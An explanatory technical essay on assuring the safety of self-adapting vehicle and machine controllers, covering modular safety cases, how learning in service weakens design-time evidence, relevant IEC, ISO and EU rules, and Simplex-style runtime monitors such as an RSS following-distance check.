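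Engineers can also arrange the safety case so that a small change affects only a small part of it. In an incremental safety case, they keep the arguments that a change does not affect and replace the others. A modular safety case makes this easier by dividing the argument in advance into modules, each with a stated guarantee and stated requirements for the rest of the argument. The radar module's guarantee might be that the measured distance is within one metre of the true one, provided that a mechanic has aligned the radar. The braking module relies on this guarantee and does not depend on how the radar achieves it. If new radar firmware still measures to within one metre, the maker only has to renew the evidence for the radar. If the error grows to 1.5 metres, engineers have to review both modules.

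The saving depends on the guarantees being complete. Suppose the new firmware filters out more noise and therefore reports each distance a tenth of a second later. Each measurement is still accurate for the moment the radar took it, but a car approaching a stationary queue at 120 km/h has moved another 3.3 metres before the controller receives it. If the guarantee does not cover delay, an automated check will pass the update. Central computers that run many functions create more of these hidden dependencies, for example because the functions share processor time.

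Regression tests are good at catching accidental damage, but a deliberate change can make the old expected result wrong. After the vessel's limit goes up to 11 bar, the test that checks whether the valve closes at 10 bar should fail. Software can report the failure, but a person has to decide whether the new behaviour is correct.

Some of the remaining work is hard to speed up. A wet-road braking test needs a car and a wet track, a record of failure-free hours starts again with each new version, and an independent assessor needs time to look for what the developers overlooked. The case for automation is still strong for changes that people make, because most updates alter only part of a system and the old version can usually stay in service while the team checks the new one.

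### Changes that nobody requests

A controller that adapts while driving does not fit this procedure, however fast the computers are. When it lowers its estimate of available braking from 8 to 5 m/s² on a wet bend, nobody has requested the change, there is no draft to analyse, and the controller starts using the new value before a person could approve it. During the ten-minute replay, a car at 120 km/h would travel 20 kilometres, probably across several more changes of road surface.

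Making the controller wait for approval could be dangerous. A maker can delay an update because the version already in the cars is usually still acceptable, but the controller changes its estimate because the old one no longer matches the road. If it kept the dry-road value while waiting, it would brake too late on the wet road.

There are also far too many changes for people to approve one by one. If a million cars each adjusted their braking model once a minute for 400 hours a year, they would make 24 billion changes a year.

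The rules on vehicle updates do not cover changes that a system makes to its own learned values. Nobody sends out a package, so there is no software update in the sense of Regulation 156, and the version number and RXSWIN stay the same. The maker's checksums do not detect these changes either. Designers have to exclude the memory that holds the learned values, because otherwise every adjustment would look like corrupted software.

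## What adaptation during operation does to the evidence

When a system changes itself during operation, nearly all of its design-time evidence may still apply, or most of it may not. This depends largely on how much of the changed system its engineers could describe and test before release.

Software engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into a target system, which does the work, and a controller (called the adapter here to avoid confusion), which changes the target system. In the car, the target system works out when to brake, and the adapter revises the braking model. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) uses this division. Its aim is for the requirements to hold before, during and after each adaptation. A team that tests the car with a dry-road value and again with a wet-road value has not tested how it behaves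 during the seconds when the adapter switches between them.

### Five kinds of adaptation

The mildest kind of adaptation is tuning a parameter within fixed bounds. The distance-keeping controller does this when it lowers its estimate of the available deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², within the range of 3 to 8 m/s² for which engineers verified the program. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

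A controller can also switch between prepared configurations. The maker might develop and test separate braking models for dry roads, wet roads and snow, and have the car switch between them. Three configurations have six possible transitions, so the team can test each one, including a change from dry to wet halfway through braking, but twenty configurations would have 380 transitions.

Reconfiguration is harder to prepare for when the software computes the new structure itself. Suppose a car runs ten functions, including distance-keeping, on four central processors. If one processor fails, a planning program spreads the functions over the other three in whatever way fits. There are 59,049 possible ways to assign ten functions to three processors, and the maker will have tested very few of them.

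A car may also connect to systems that it meets on the road. If the vehicle ahead, from another maker, can send a radio message the moment it brakes, the car's controller might follow it more closely. Each maker tested its own vehicle, but nobody tested the two together. If the message takes 0.3 seconds longer to arrive than the controller's engineers assumed, the car travels another ten metres at 120 km/h before it starts to brake.

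Learning in service changes the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For example, the controller might use a neural network, rather than a formula with an adjustable number, to predict stopping distance from speed, temperature and wheel slip. If it retrains the network a little each time the car brakes, the car's braking will depend partly on where its owner has driven it.

The evidence for a system that never changes can also become invalid, because the system's surroundings change. For example, a non-adaptive controller might assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s² on wet roads, which was correct on every wet road where the maker tested it. If a road authority then lays a smoother surface that allows only 4 m/s², stopping from 120 km/h takes 139 metres instead of 111. Even with the controller's 17-metre margin, the car would hit a stationary queue at about 34 km/h. A ban on adaptation would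 keep the program identical to the assessed version but would not prevent this collision, whereas a good adapter might.

### The evidence that each kind invalidates

In the table, "stands" means the original evidence still applies, provided the team examined the adapter before release. "Weakened" means the evidence covers only part of the running system or only some of its possible states. "Lost" means the evidence no longer describes the running system.

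| Evidence | Tuning within bounds | Prepared configurations | Unlisted structures | Partners met at runtime | Learning in service | Fixed system, changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Stands | Stands | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Requirements tracing | Stands | Stands | Lost | Weakened | Lost | Stands |
| Test coverage | Weakened | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Lost | Weakened |
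| Timing | Stands | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Stands | Stands |
| Separation of functions | Stands | Stands | Lost | Weakened | Stands | Stands |
| Configuration record | Weakened | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Lost | Stands |
| Independent assessment | Stands | Stands | Lost | Weakened | Lost | Weakened |

Adaptation affects the hazard analysis less than most of the other evidence because the analysis starts from what the vehicle does. Late braking is dangerous whichever processor or model causes it, although adaptation adds new causes. Cooperation between vehicles can also add new hazards. If two vehicles from different makers follow at a distance that is safe only while their radio link works, the hazard may appear in neither maker's analysis.

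When vehicles from two makers cooperate, each maker's evidence still covers its own vehicle, so every entry for partners is "weakened". The missing evidence is about the connection between the vehicles, such as the total delay from one vehicle's brake pedal to the other's brakes.

A network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are, so learning does not change its longest calculation time. But retraining also needs processor time. If it runs on the same processor without a protected time slot, it could delay the braking request due every 20 milliseconds, which would invalidate the timing evidence too.

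A maker can repair some of these losses easily. The car can restore the configuration record for a tuned parameter by logging one number and the time. Logging every weight of a network after each braking manoeuvre takes far more storage, and an investigator who recovered the weights would still struggle to work out why the car braked late.

### From a friction value to a learned braking model

Consider first a controller that tunes only its estimate of the available deceleration. Once a second it measures the grip and moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the measurement. The car drives from a dry road onto a wet one, so the estimate starts at 8 m/s² and should fall to 5. After *n* updates it is

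5 + 3 × 0.75ⁿ.

After four seconds the estimate is 5.95 m/s², and the controller calculates a stopping distance of 93 metres. The car needs 111 metres, so it would start braking almost 18 metres late, slightly more than its margin allows. After five seconds the margin covers the error. Every estimate lies within the verified range, yet for more than four seconds the car could not have stopped safely for a queue.

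Settling time is the time an adapter takes to bring the system to an acceptable state. Cheng and colleagues list it among the properties that engineers should check, together with overshoot (going past the right value) and stability. Moving three quarters of the way at each update would shorten the settling time but make the controller more sensitive to bad measurements. One false reading of 8 m/s² on the wet road would raise the estimate from 5 to 7.25 instead of 5.75. The team therefore has to produce new evidence about the adapter, while most of the evidence about the braking program remains valid.

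The number of combinations to test grows quickly if the controller tunes several values. Between 3 and 8 m/s² there are 51 values in steps of 0.1. If the controller also estimates the car's load, the slope, the tyre wear and the brake delay, each with 51 possible values, there are 345 million combinations. A thousand computers that each simulate one combination per second would finish in four days. With ten such parameters they would take nearly four million years, so the team has to test a sample or prove mathematically that the result is safe across whole ranges.

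Cheng and colleagues see an advantage in checking at runtime because many values that were undecided during development are fixed by then. The car has one load and is on one slope, so it only has to check the combination it is about to use. Some properties, such as delay, are also easier to measure in a running system than to predict. Runtime checking helps only if the car can judge the combination reliably, and someone has to produce the evidence for that check before release.

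A learned braking model removes much of the structure that these methods rely on. An engineer can say what each term in the formula *v*²/(2*a*) means and which requirement it serves, but probably no single weight in a network of 10,000 represents the road surface. Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because one test may run every line of the network's code. The car's behavior depends on the weights, which those coverage measures don't take into account.

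Continued learning can also make a model worse at handling rare but critical cases, because repeated learning from common cases may steer it away from them. The model then gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), discusses this problem in its introduction.

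For example, suppose a car brakes 10,000 times in a year, and ten of those are hard stops on wet roads. Learning reduces the model's typical error in ordinary braking from 0.3 to 0.2 m/s², but raises its error in the hard wet stops from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s². The average error over all 10,000 falls by about a third, so the model appears to have improved. But on a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5 m/s², the model may now predict 7.5 m/s², causing the car to start braking 37 metres too late.

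Cautious braking limits what the controller can learn. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², the controller learns that the road allows at least that deceleration, but not whether it allows 4 or 8 m/s². The most useful data come from emergencies, which people are unwilling to cause for training.

Learning also makes the cars different from one another. Braband and Schäbe require all copies of a trained system to be similar and to work in similar surroundings. Cars that had each learned from their own journeys would no longer meet this requirement. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* calls for revalidation of the whole system after any retraining. A car that retrains after every braking manoeuvre would therefore need 10,000 validations a year.

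The maker can instead keep much of the benefit by collecting braking data from its cars, retraining the network in a laboratory, testing the result and sending it out as an update. The network in each car stays frozen between updates, and every new version is a modification that people can assess. Adaptation is slower, however, because a car cannot use data from one wet bend when it reaches the next.

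### A hazard analysis that includes the adapter

Because an adapter can cause an accident, the hazard analysis has to include it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that adjusts its brake controller wrongly, so it brakes less effectively than conditions require. Diemert and Weber found that nearly all earlier methods for self-adaptive systems looked for hazards in the target system and assumed the adapter worked as intended.

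Their method extends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many traditional methods start from the ways a component might fail. Analysts draw the commands and feedback that connect the parts of a system and ask whether each command could be dangerous if a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each of these "unsafe control actions" could come about. For the distance-keeping controller, one would be changing too late from the dry-road value to the wet-road value, which can happen even when no part is broken.

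Diemert and Weber add a standard diagram of an adapter. The adapter monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether a change is needed, plans the change and carries it out. All four steps share a store of knowledge. Analysts also classify each adaptation by what engineers can show about its safety before release.

| Type | What engineers can show before release | Example in the car |
|---|---|---|
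| 0 | The adaptation does not affect a safety function | Dimming the display at night |
| I | Every available option is safe in all conditions | Choosing between following gaps that are all long enough for ice |
| II | Each option is safe under stated conditions | Choosing the dry, wet or snow model |
| III | The options do not exist yet, or nobody can show in advance that they are safe | Learning a new braking model |

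Tuning the deceleration within its bounds is closest to type II, because the value of 8 m/s² is safe only on a dry road. Before the adapter applies a type II option, it must obtain evidence that the stated conditions hold. For type III, it must assess the option itself. Diemert and Weber let a system return to an earlier configuration when the conditions for it hold again, for example when a car leaves the rain. Their previous definition of type II allowed only changes with increasingly strict conditions.

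The type determines what the analysts must consider. Even a type 0 adapter might do harm by requesting so many measurements that a critical program runs short of processor time. For type I, the analysts must consider what happens if data corruption adds an unsafe option to the approved list. For type II, they must consider late or missing information about the surroundings. For type III, they also consider whether the system will reach a safe configuration in time if no acceptable option exists, and whether the adapter's goals conflict or have become outdated.

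Diemert and Weber applied the method to a simple water heater of their own and to two published research systems, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Accident scenarios | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

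In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle begins to take measurements more slowly. The vehicle detects the change, but its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses a speed that is too high for the sensor and records inaccurate data. Checking whether the adapter had detected the slower sensor would not have revealed the problem.

These results show that analysts can use the method on different kinds of system and that it produces specific requirements for the adapter. Diemert and Weber did not compare the method with ordinary STPA to see whether it finds more hazards, or test whether different analysts would reach the same results. For type III systems, the method can identify how a learned braking model might become dangerous and what the car should do in response, but it cannot establish before release that a model the car has yet to learn will be safe.

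### Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3

The current edition of IEC 61508 contains little about adaptation. Table A.2 in Part 3, which lists techniques for software architecture, has one row for artificial intelligence used in fault correction and another for dynamic reconfiguration. Both are graded NR (not recommended) at SIL 2 to 4, so a developer who uses either has to justify it. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a survey of technical standards for German workplaces, points out that at SIL 1 the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI for fault correction.

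The text of the standard does not support reading these rows as a ban on learning systems, because NR is not a prohibition and neither row is about learning in general. Some engineers do read them that way. *Safety design concepts*, for example, treats "recursive learning as dynamic reconfiguration" and lists it among the things that, in its assessment, current standards do not allow or strongly prohibit.

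According to Part 7 of the standard, the AI row covers AI that forecasts and corrects faults or supports maintenance and supervision. An example would be a program that detects drift in a pressure sensor and corrects its readings. Braband and Schäbe likewise understand dynamic reconfiguration as a reaction to a fault in the control system. They argue that AI performing the control function itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault. On their reading, a network that predicts stopping distances falls under neither row.

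Braband and Schäbe are right about the wording, but this helps the developer less than it seems. They explain that using AI for fault correction would make a control system unpredictable, and a control function that keeps changing its own braking model is hardly more predictable. Its developer must also still meet the standard's other requirements, including those for specification, testing and modification. The safest conclusion is that Table A.2 was not written with such systems in mind. Becker and colleagues likewise find that IEC 61508 does not consider the particular features of AI, "let alone learning systems".

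In practice, a developer can use a frozen model under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 if an assessor can be persuaded to accept it, but the standard has no procedure for accepting a model that learns in service. The distance-keeping controller falls under ISO 26262, but a driverless factory truck with much the same function could fall under IEC 61508 or a machinery standard based on it.

### The technology classes of TR 5469

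TR 5469, published in 2024, gives developers a more useful way to sort AI systems. It divides AI technology into three classes according to whether suitable safety methods exist. Because it is a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements.

| Class | Can engineers develop and assess it under existing functional safety standards? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Not fully, but they can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence |
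| III | No, and they cannot identify sufficient other methods either |

The class depends on the technology and on what engineers know about it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, a model is easier to show to be suitable when it rests on a known scientific relationship between inputs and outputs. A program that estimates grip from wheel slip within fixed bounds could therefore belong to class I, even though it adapts. A frozen network that recognises vehicles is a plausible class II system. A braking network that keeps learning on the road would probably belong to class III today, because nobody has an accepted method for showing that its future versions will be safe, though better methods could move it into class II.

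The report also defines usage levels, which describe how much influence the AI can have on safety. A network that triggers braking has far more influence than one that only helps engineers choose test cases. The report combines class and usage level to give a rough indication of risk.

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, the report describes three stages: collecting data, deriving a model from the data and human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. Developers set acceptance criteria for each stage. Becker and colleagues, writing while the report was still being prepared, called its approach of accepting risk on the basis of probabilities "as promising as it is controversial".

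Despite the warning in its introduction, TR 5469 does not forbid learning in service, and it has a subclause on the problems of learning from the environment. One method it suggests is a failure analysis for offline training, which suits a model that developers train and then freeze.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 adds the technology classes. The final votes on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's project records still list both parts as in development.

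The 2025 drafts of these parts differ on which classes the standard covers. The Part 1 draft covers class I without further conditions and class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although according to a note, safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

The draft scope of Part 3 names classes I, II and III together. The sentence is garbled, with two phrases run together, and TS 22440 is mentioned only in a note. Taken literally, the sentence would apply the standard's software requirements to class III software, which Part 1 excludes. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes.

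Part 1's version makes more sense. According to the foreword to the IEC draft of Part 3, the draft's only AI content is references in the scope to outside guidance. Even if class III stayed in that scope, developers would find no special requirements there for making such software acceptable. The published wording will decide which classes the standard covers, and the summaries prepared for the final vote do not settle the question. The one for Part 1 mentions a clarification on AI, but IEC's list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI.

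Neither draft scope distinguishes frozen models from models that learn in service. If Part 1's wording prevails, a frozen class II network can come under the standard through TS 22440. An adaptive program with tight bounds might qualify as class I. The learned braking model would be outside the standard as long as it was in class III.

Part 3 also has a new annex on "data driven systems", but its headings concern systems that people configure with data, not machine learning. The draft still includes Table A.2. IEC kept the old reference numbers for techniques and marked deleted techniques "Not Used", so developers will be able to see at once whether the published edition keeps the rows on AI and dynamic reconfiguration.

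### TS 22440 and ISO/PAS 8800

The plan for class II depends on TS 22440, which ISO and IEC are still preparing. It will have several parts, the first of which contains the requirements. According to DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, that part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II systems to requirements that are not yet final.

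The published scope of TS 22440 neither includes nor excludes learning in service. The second use it lists, conventional safety functions that protect against failures of AI-controlled equipment, may matter most for systems that learn, because such a function could limit the harm from a bad learned model. The safety claim would then rest mainly on the conventional function, which stays the same while the model changes.

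Since December 2024, carmakers have had a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in the safety-related electronic systems of road vehicles. It connects the requirements of ISO 26262 with those of ISO 21448. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, choose and check suitable data, train and test the model, and present an argument that it is safe enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI systems after release. Makers monitor the AI in the field for signs that conditions have changed or that the model performs worse than expected. If they need a better model, they return to development, retrain it and assess the new version before releasing it. This approach suits models that stay fixed between updates. If cars learned while driving, their maker would have to build a safety argument for every model that learning might produce, and ISO/PAS 8800 offers no ready-made way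 to do so.

### Self-evolving behaviour in EU machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to the driverless factory truck but not to ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules. Becker and colleagues described the European Commission's 2021 proposal, under which manufacturers could no longer certify AI-based safety functions themselves and an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, would have to examine them.

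The adopted Regulation has a narrower rule, which requires a notified body for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and for similar systems built into machines when they perform safety functions. The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The ordinary meaning suggests a system that keeps changing after it is sold, which would exclude a frozen network. However, one could argue that a frozen network should also be covered, because its behaviour evolved during training and it can be just as hard to inspect. Manufacturers of frozen systems therefore face some uncertainty about whether they need outside certification.

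The Regulation allows learning in service under certain conditions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must establish the limits of the safety functions and consider how the machine's behaviour could foreseeably evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

Further conditions apply to self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy. The machine must stay within its defined task and the space in which it may move. It must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

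These are legal objectives, and the Regulation leaves the engineering methods to manufacturers and standards. A manufacturer could let its factory truck learn how well it brakes on different floors, but before selling the truck, the manufacturer would have to convince a notified body that nothing the truck might learn could make it stop too late.

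## Keeping adaptation within limits approved in advance

A maker can let a system adapt within a fixed boundary instead of showing that everything it might learn is safe. If engineers show before release that the system is safe everywhere inside the boundary, and that the adapter cannot take it outside, assessors need to know very little about the adapter. They can judge the boundary under ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 like any other design, because it stays the same while the system learns. A bad learned braking model might then make a car slow or uncomfortable, but not dangerous.

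The boundary can be a list of tested configurations, a monitor that overrides dangerous commands, or a check that proves each manoeuvre safe before the car begins it.

### Prepared configurations

SafeAdapt, an EU project, developed the list approach for electric cars whose brakes have no mechanical backup. If the control unit that runs the braking software fails, another unit has to take over while the car is moving. Aircraft often carry two or three complete sets of equipment for this purpose, but that is too expensive for most cars. In *SafeAdapt*, Schleiss, Zeller and colleagues proposed instead running a second copy of the braking software on a control unit that also does other work.

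During design, engineers describe the configurations, the permitted changes between them and the longest time each change may take. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Adaptive Software for Fully Electric Vehicles*, software can then generate valid configurations for all the failure scenarios, and engineers can verify them early. While the car is running, a program called the platform core detects the failure, switches to the copy and redirects messages to it so that other programs don't keep sending data to the failed unit. AUTOSAR, the car industry's common software architecture, did not allow message routes to change at runtime, so the project planned to extend it.

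A fixed list of configurations greatly reduces the testing. Ten functions can be assigned to three processors in 59,049 ways. Instead of preparing for every possible assignment, the maker can choose one for each combination of working and failed processors. A system with four processors, up to two of which may fail, then needs 11 configurations: one with every processor working, four with one failed and six with two failed. If processors fail one at a time, there are 16 transitions between these configurations, and a team can test them all.

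Transitions between configurations need as much care as the configurations themselves. If moving the braking software takes 100 milliseconds, the distance-keeping controller's watchdog, which waits only 60 milliseconds for a braking request, will treat a successful change as a failure. Engineers could make the watchdog wait longer, but it would then respond more slowly to real failures. *A safe generic adaptation mechanism for smart cars* (Ruiz, Juez and colleagues, 2015) analysed SafeAdapt's mechanism for new hazards of this general kind and derived a minimum set of properties that a car needs to adapt safely.

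The project put its design into a prototype electric car and evaluated it in a driving simulator. Schleiss and colleagues planned to follow a lifecycle based on ISO 26262 and keep the records that an assessor would need, but certification was outside the project's scope.

Configurations prepared in advance work better for handling a broken processor than for handling changing weather. A processor that has stopped responding is easy to detect. But a car with separate braking models for dry roads, wet roads and snow has to recognise which surface it is on, and a road with scattered wet patches may not fit any of the three.

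### A complex controller and a simple monitor

A list approved in advance cannot include a braking model that the car has not yet learned. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead lets the main controller learn and checks its actions. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that only a simple fallback controller and the decision module that switches to it need certification in advance, so the main controller can be too complex to verify.

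The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller produces highly optimised behaviour, while a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. *Certified Control* (2021), which gives this example, also explains when a Simplex system should switch to its fallback. Engineers work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe, and the decision module switches at the edge of this region. Checking only whether the system is safe now could trigger the switch too late, because a car ten metres from a wall at 120 km/h has not crashed but can no longer stop in time.

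The switching module also needs a margin, because the system keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the region by the furthest the system can move in one time step. A car approaching a stationary queue at 120 km/h travels 0.67 metres in 20 milliseconds, so the module has to switch at least that distance earlier.

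In aviation, engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for it. Auto GCAS, for example, stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground by switching to a predefined fallback manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a disagreement about how much engineers must prove about the fallback. Some put most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, while others make no assumptions about the fallback's safety. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued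 unsafe commands.

Carmakers can fit a monitor into ISO 26262 through ASIL decomposition. The ASIL C requirement not to brake too late can become an ASIL C requirement on the monitor and a QM requirement on the learning controller. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends this division. The monitor must then meet the whole safety requirement, and the engineers must show that it is sufficiently independent of the controller. They have to check for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, and for failures that could spread from one to the other. The monitor and fallback must also run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses. If they share a processor with the learning controller, one crash can stop all three.

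A second learning controller is a poor substitute for a simple monitor because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, learned components often share faults. For example, two networks trained on similar images may fail to detect the same motorcycle.

### A monitor for the following distance

For the distance-keeping controller, the condition to check is whether the gap is long enough. A suitable formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it in full. With simpler symbols, the shortest safe gap is

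*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*).

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead and *ρ* is the response time. The car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time and can then brake at *b* or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes no harder than *c*. The formula covers the worst case, in which the car speeds up until the response takes effect while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

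Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 120 km/h on a dry road, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the car accelerates at up to 2 m/s². It can brake at 8 m/s², and the vehicle ahead at up to 10 m/s². The safe gap is then

16.7 + 0.25 + 73.7 − 55.6 = 35 metres.

If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the required gap is 91 metres. The monitor recalculates the required gap every 20 milliseconds. If the measured gap is shorter, the monitor discards the controller's request and applies the brakes.

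An RSS rule consists of such a condition and a "proper response". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) shows how to prove that the response prevents a collision, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for two cars travelling in the same direction. The proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so it still holds if the controller has just learned a new braking model.

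The monitor's protection depends on the braking values it uses. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², a monitor that still uses 8 m/s² will work exactly as specified but not trigger braking until the queue is 91 metres away. The car needs 135 metres to stop, so it hits the queue at about 76 km/h.

| Monitor's assumption | Own braking / braking of vehicle ahead (m/s²) | Gap behind a vehicle at 120 km/h | Distance from a stationary queue |
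|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 8 / 10 | 35 m | 91 m |
| Wet road | 5 / 6 | 42 m | 135 m |
| Worst case for both vehicles | 3 / 10 | 158 m | 213 m |

A wrong friction value matters less behind a moving vehicle, because a wet road lengthens that vehicle's stopping distance too.

The monitor could take its braking value from the controller's adaptive model, but an error in the model would also disable the check on it. If the monitor instead assumed the worst case at all times, the car would have to stay 158 metres, or nearly five seconds, behind the vehicle ahead. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the monitor would keep braking.

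A separate friction estimate would help if it were available early enough. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) presents a method that detects when the tyres slip and calculates the maximum friction at that moment. It distinguished between two test surfaces, but a car in traffic should have the estimate before its tyres slip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) estimates friction afterwards from recorded drives and adds an uncertainty interval. In simulation it was notably more accurate than the methods it was compared with, but it followed the transitions between surfaces less closely because it had few data points there. The distance-keeping car most needs a good estimate when the road changes from dry to wet. A map built from earlier drives also cannot show that it has since started to rain.

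Defenders of monitors can reply that the car doesn't need an exact friction estimate. If deceleration could be as low as 3 m/s², the monitor can limit the car to 80 km/h, which cuts the worst-case distance needed to stop for a stationary queue from 213 metres to 101. The monitor can also accept a lower braking estimate immediately but require independent evidence before accepting a higher one. Both measures make the car slower on some roads with good grip, but they remove the need to trust the learned model.

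### Proving each manoeuvre before it starts

A following-distance formula covers only one situation. UnCoVerCPS, another EU project, developed a more general method in which the car checks each planned manoeuvre against everything nearby traffic might do. The project's last assessment, *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards* (Camus, 2019), describes the steps.

Before release, engineers build simple models of pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries. They deliberately overestimate how fast each can move and accelerate, and use traffic rules to exclude some behaviour. They also model their own car, including uncertainty about its mass and the road's friction. They prepare a library of short manoeuvres and calculate the reachable set of each, meaning all the states the car could reach given these uncertainties. A second manoeuvre can follow a first if every possible end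 state of the first is an acceptable starting state for the second.

On the road, the car predicts the whole area that other traffic could occupy. It joins manoeuvres from the library into a plan and checks that its own possible positions never overlap that area. If another driver breaks a traffic rule, the car drops the assumptions that depended on that rule. Every plan must end with a braking manoeuvre, which the car also checks. The car follows a new plan only after the check succeeds. Until then it continues with the old plan, and if it finds no safe replacement in time, it carries out the old plan's braking manoeuvre.

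Suppose the model covers braking rates from 4.5 to 8 m/s². A car braking from 120 km/h could then stop between 69 and 123 metres ahead, so the check rejects the plan if a queue might be less than 123 metres away. If the road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 139 metres to stop, and the proof fails for the same reason as the simple monitor's.

Camus rated how much the method could contribute to each part of ISO 26262. The technical safety concept, the software safety requirements, the software architecture and software integration testing each received both "high potential" and "problematic" ratings. "Problematic" meant that the method might compromise certification, for example because it was immature. Hazard analysis received a medium rating because simulation could help analysts study how a situation develops. The method made no difference to most other parts.

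He concluded that nobody could say in general whether a car built this way was certifiable, because certification applies to a complete vehicle and the project had left out sensors and actuators. Most of the project's techniques were also far from mature. The worst-case running time of some calculations was uncertain, which is a serious weakness in a check that must finish before the car moves on. But he thought it a great advantage that the planning checks relied on explicit models rather than deep learning.

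Camus recommended a design much like Simplex. A primary channel would handle comfort and efficiency, using AI if necessary, while a separate "safing" channel would use the online check, simple conservative physics and mature software methods. He expected the checking software to need something like ASIL B, depending on the vehicle. The monitor for the distance-keeping controller would need ASIL C, because the controller's safety goal has that level and a monitor that carries the whole requirement inherits it.

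This was the project's own assessment, and no certification body has to follow it. But its main point is convincing, because it identifies a part of the system that an assessor could examine by existing methods. Camus also says that adaptive control at the level of steering and braking can still be managed under traditional standards. Tuning a friction value within fixed bounds is similar to that kind of control, but learning a whole new braking model probably isn't.

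### Monitoring what the car sees

All these checks depend on the car correctly detecting what is in front of it. If the perception software misses a motorcycle, the monitor calculates a safe gap to the lorry beyond it. UnCoVerCPS did not address perception, which Camus called probably the weakest link.

The hazard is also difficult to state as a condition that a monitor can check. A monitor can easily check whether a gap is less than 35 metres, but to check whether the network has overlooked somebody, it would need its own way to detect the people present. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that traditional monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and define the hazard formally. For complex vision tasks, there is often no straightforward way to get that measurement without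 a neural network.

One approach is to compare several networks. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A majority of independent perception paths must confirm each object in the zone, and large disagreements raise an alarm. This focuses the check on objects the car might hit, but it can't detect a motorcycle that every path has missed.

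Other monitors check for signs that a network is about to make a mistake. Dario and colleagues tested three together on a program that finds runways in images taken during landing. One rejected images taken from outside the permitted approach path, another rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the network. Without monitors, the program was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The monitors together caught nearly half of these errors, leaving undetected errors on 10.5% of the images. They also rejected images that the program had handled correctly, which made up 31% of the test set.

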